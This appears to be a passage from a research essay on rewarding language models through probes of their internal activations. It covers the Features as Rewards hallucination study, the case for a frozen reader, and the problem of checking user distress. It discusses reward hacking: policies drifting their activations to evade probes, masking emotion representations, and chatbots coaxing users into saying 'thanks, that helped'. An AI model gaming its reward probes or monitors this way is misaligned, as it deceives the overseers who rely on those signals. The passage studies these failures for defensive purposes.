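*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an author's emotions can be inferred from text. The study collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions in their own posts. Other people and five language models then tried to match those labels, choosing from the same list of emotions that Choi and Weber used. The language models had an average F1 score of 0.40. Human annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and those who differed from the author on at least two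 of these scored 0.28.

More than half of the posts included images, so the readers often had more than text to go on. The writers also labelled what they thought each post *expressed*, which may differ from what they felt. On the other hand, choosing among 28 categories is hard, and telling despair from contentment is easier than telling annoyance from disappointment. A conversation also allows follow-up questions. Still, the result is awkward for developers who would train a probe on outside raters' labels, because the raters were worse at the task than the models their labels would be used to teach.

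### Rewarding what a frozen model represents

Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR) is the clearest demonstration so far that a model can learn from its internal variables. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire developed it in *Features as Rewards* (2026) to reduce hallucinations, the false claims a model makes up. RLFR computes the reward from activations, whereas RLVER used an emotion score written out by a simulated user.

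The researchers had Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, write long answers to factual questions. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the claims and checked them by searching the web. The researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to find the claims and predict Gemini's verdicts. Whenever a probe flags a claim as a likely hallucination, the model being trained must decide in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and write a short note stating its decision. Two more probes estimate whether a retraction or correction has dealt with the error. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic.

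To compute the reward during training, the team runs the policy's note through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applies the probes to that copy's activations, never to the policy's own.

The headline result is 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. To reach this figure, the system generates 32 candidate notes for each flagged claim and uses the probes to choose among them. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

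| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The policy hallucinates less without any help | 10 |
| Notes inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Notes retract or correct errors already made | 13 |

For every 100 false claims the original model made, the trained policy would make about 90 on its own and 42 with the whole system running. Only about 10 points of that 58-point reduction come from the policy hallucinating less when unmonitored. The policy didn't achieve this by making fewer claims, since its answers averaged 63.4 claims, compared with 63.6 before training. But even without this training, the probes and inserted notes reduced the original model's false claims by roughly 31%. The same grader supplied the training labels and measured the results, though the team audited its verdicts by hand.

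Two other findings favour internal variables. Prasad and colleagues asked Gemma to grade candidate notes in words, on a scale from 1 to 10. With 256 candidates, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. As in Ferrara's experiment, the activations held information that was missing from the model's answers. The probes were also cheaper, with rewards for the first 300 training steps costing about $3,800 in computing, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

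### Why freezing the reader helps

Let $h_\theta(y)$ be the activations of a model with parameters $\theta$ when it processes a text $y$, and let $f$ be the probe. Developers could reward

$$f\big(h_\theta(y)\big) \quad \text{or} \quad f\big(h_{\theta_0}(y)\big)$$

where $\theta$ are the policy's current parameters and $\theta_0$ those of the frozen copy. If the probe reads the current policy, two versions of the policy can write the same text and earn different rewards, which makes room for the evasion that Byrnes described. With the frozen copy, the same text always earns the same reward, so the policy has to change what it writes.

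Such evasion does happen. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a model's activations can drift during training so that a fixed probe misreads them, and that a probe's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how accurate it will remain. Sofroniew and colleagues assumed that their emotion vectors kept their meaning through Claude's post-training, and their results were consistent with this. But they extracted the vectors from the finished model, so the training can't have rewarded a favourable reading of them. Anthropic raises the related concern that training a model not to express emotions might teach it to mask the underlying representations rather than remove them.

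RLFR showed no sign of such drift. When Prasad and colleagues applied the reward probes to the trained policy instead of the frozen copy, the success rates barely changed. They conclude that, in this case, learning to fix errors was easier for the policy than learning to evade the probes, but add that more training might change that.

The policy can still find text that a frozen reader misjudges, just as it could with an external estimator. The frozen reader receives everything the chatbot wrote, which is effectively a complete log of the chatbot's actions, so it can discount some tricks. If the chatbot writes "please tell me you feel better", a good language model may well give less weight to the user's agreement. But the frozen reader can't learn from the conversations that training produces. Suppose it has learned that 80% of users who write "thanks, that helped" have really been helped.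 The chatbot then finds a way of ending conversations that gets the same words from many users it hasn't helped, and the true figure falls to 50%. If the reader doesn't recognise the technique, it will still estimate 80%.

A belief that the agent keeps up to date could correct this error, but the way the agent represents that belief can drift. As a compromise, developers could periodically replace the frozen copy and retrain the probes on it, though they would need new labels each time.

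### Checking a fact and checking a feeling

Prasad and colleagues could get such labels because whether a historical figure was born in 1809 doesn't depend on what the model writes, and a grader can look it up in sources the model didn't produce. They could therefore check that the probes were calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims given a 70% chance of being false were false. They also found that the probes caught only 56% of hallucinations in the trained policy's answers, so a developer can work on the 44% that the probes missed.

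No independent record shows whether a user is suffering, and the chatbot can influence what the user reports. The user's state also changes during the conversation, partly because of the chatbot, so a label collected the next day may describe a different state. If a distress probe detected only 56% of the users who were suffering, developers might never find out, because most of the users it missed could be people who write as if nothing were wrong.

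Prasad and colleagues suggest using a more expensive verifier when a probe's reading is uncertain. For suffering, the equivalent might be a person who contacts the user independently of the chatbot. But a cheerful message from someone in despair can produce a confident reading of no distress, so nobody would contact that user. Developers would therefore also need to contact some users at random, including those with such readings.
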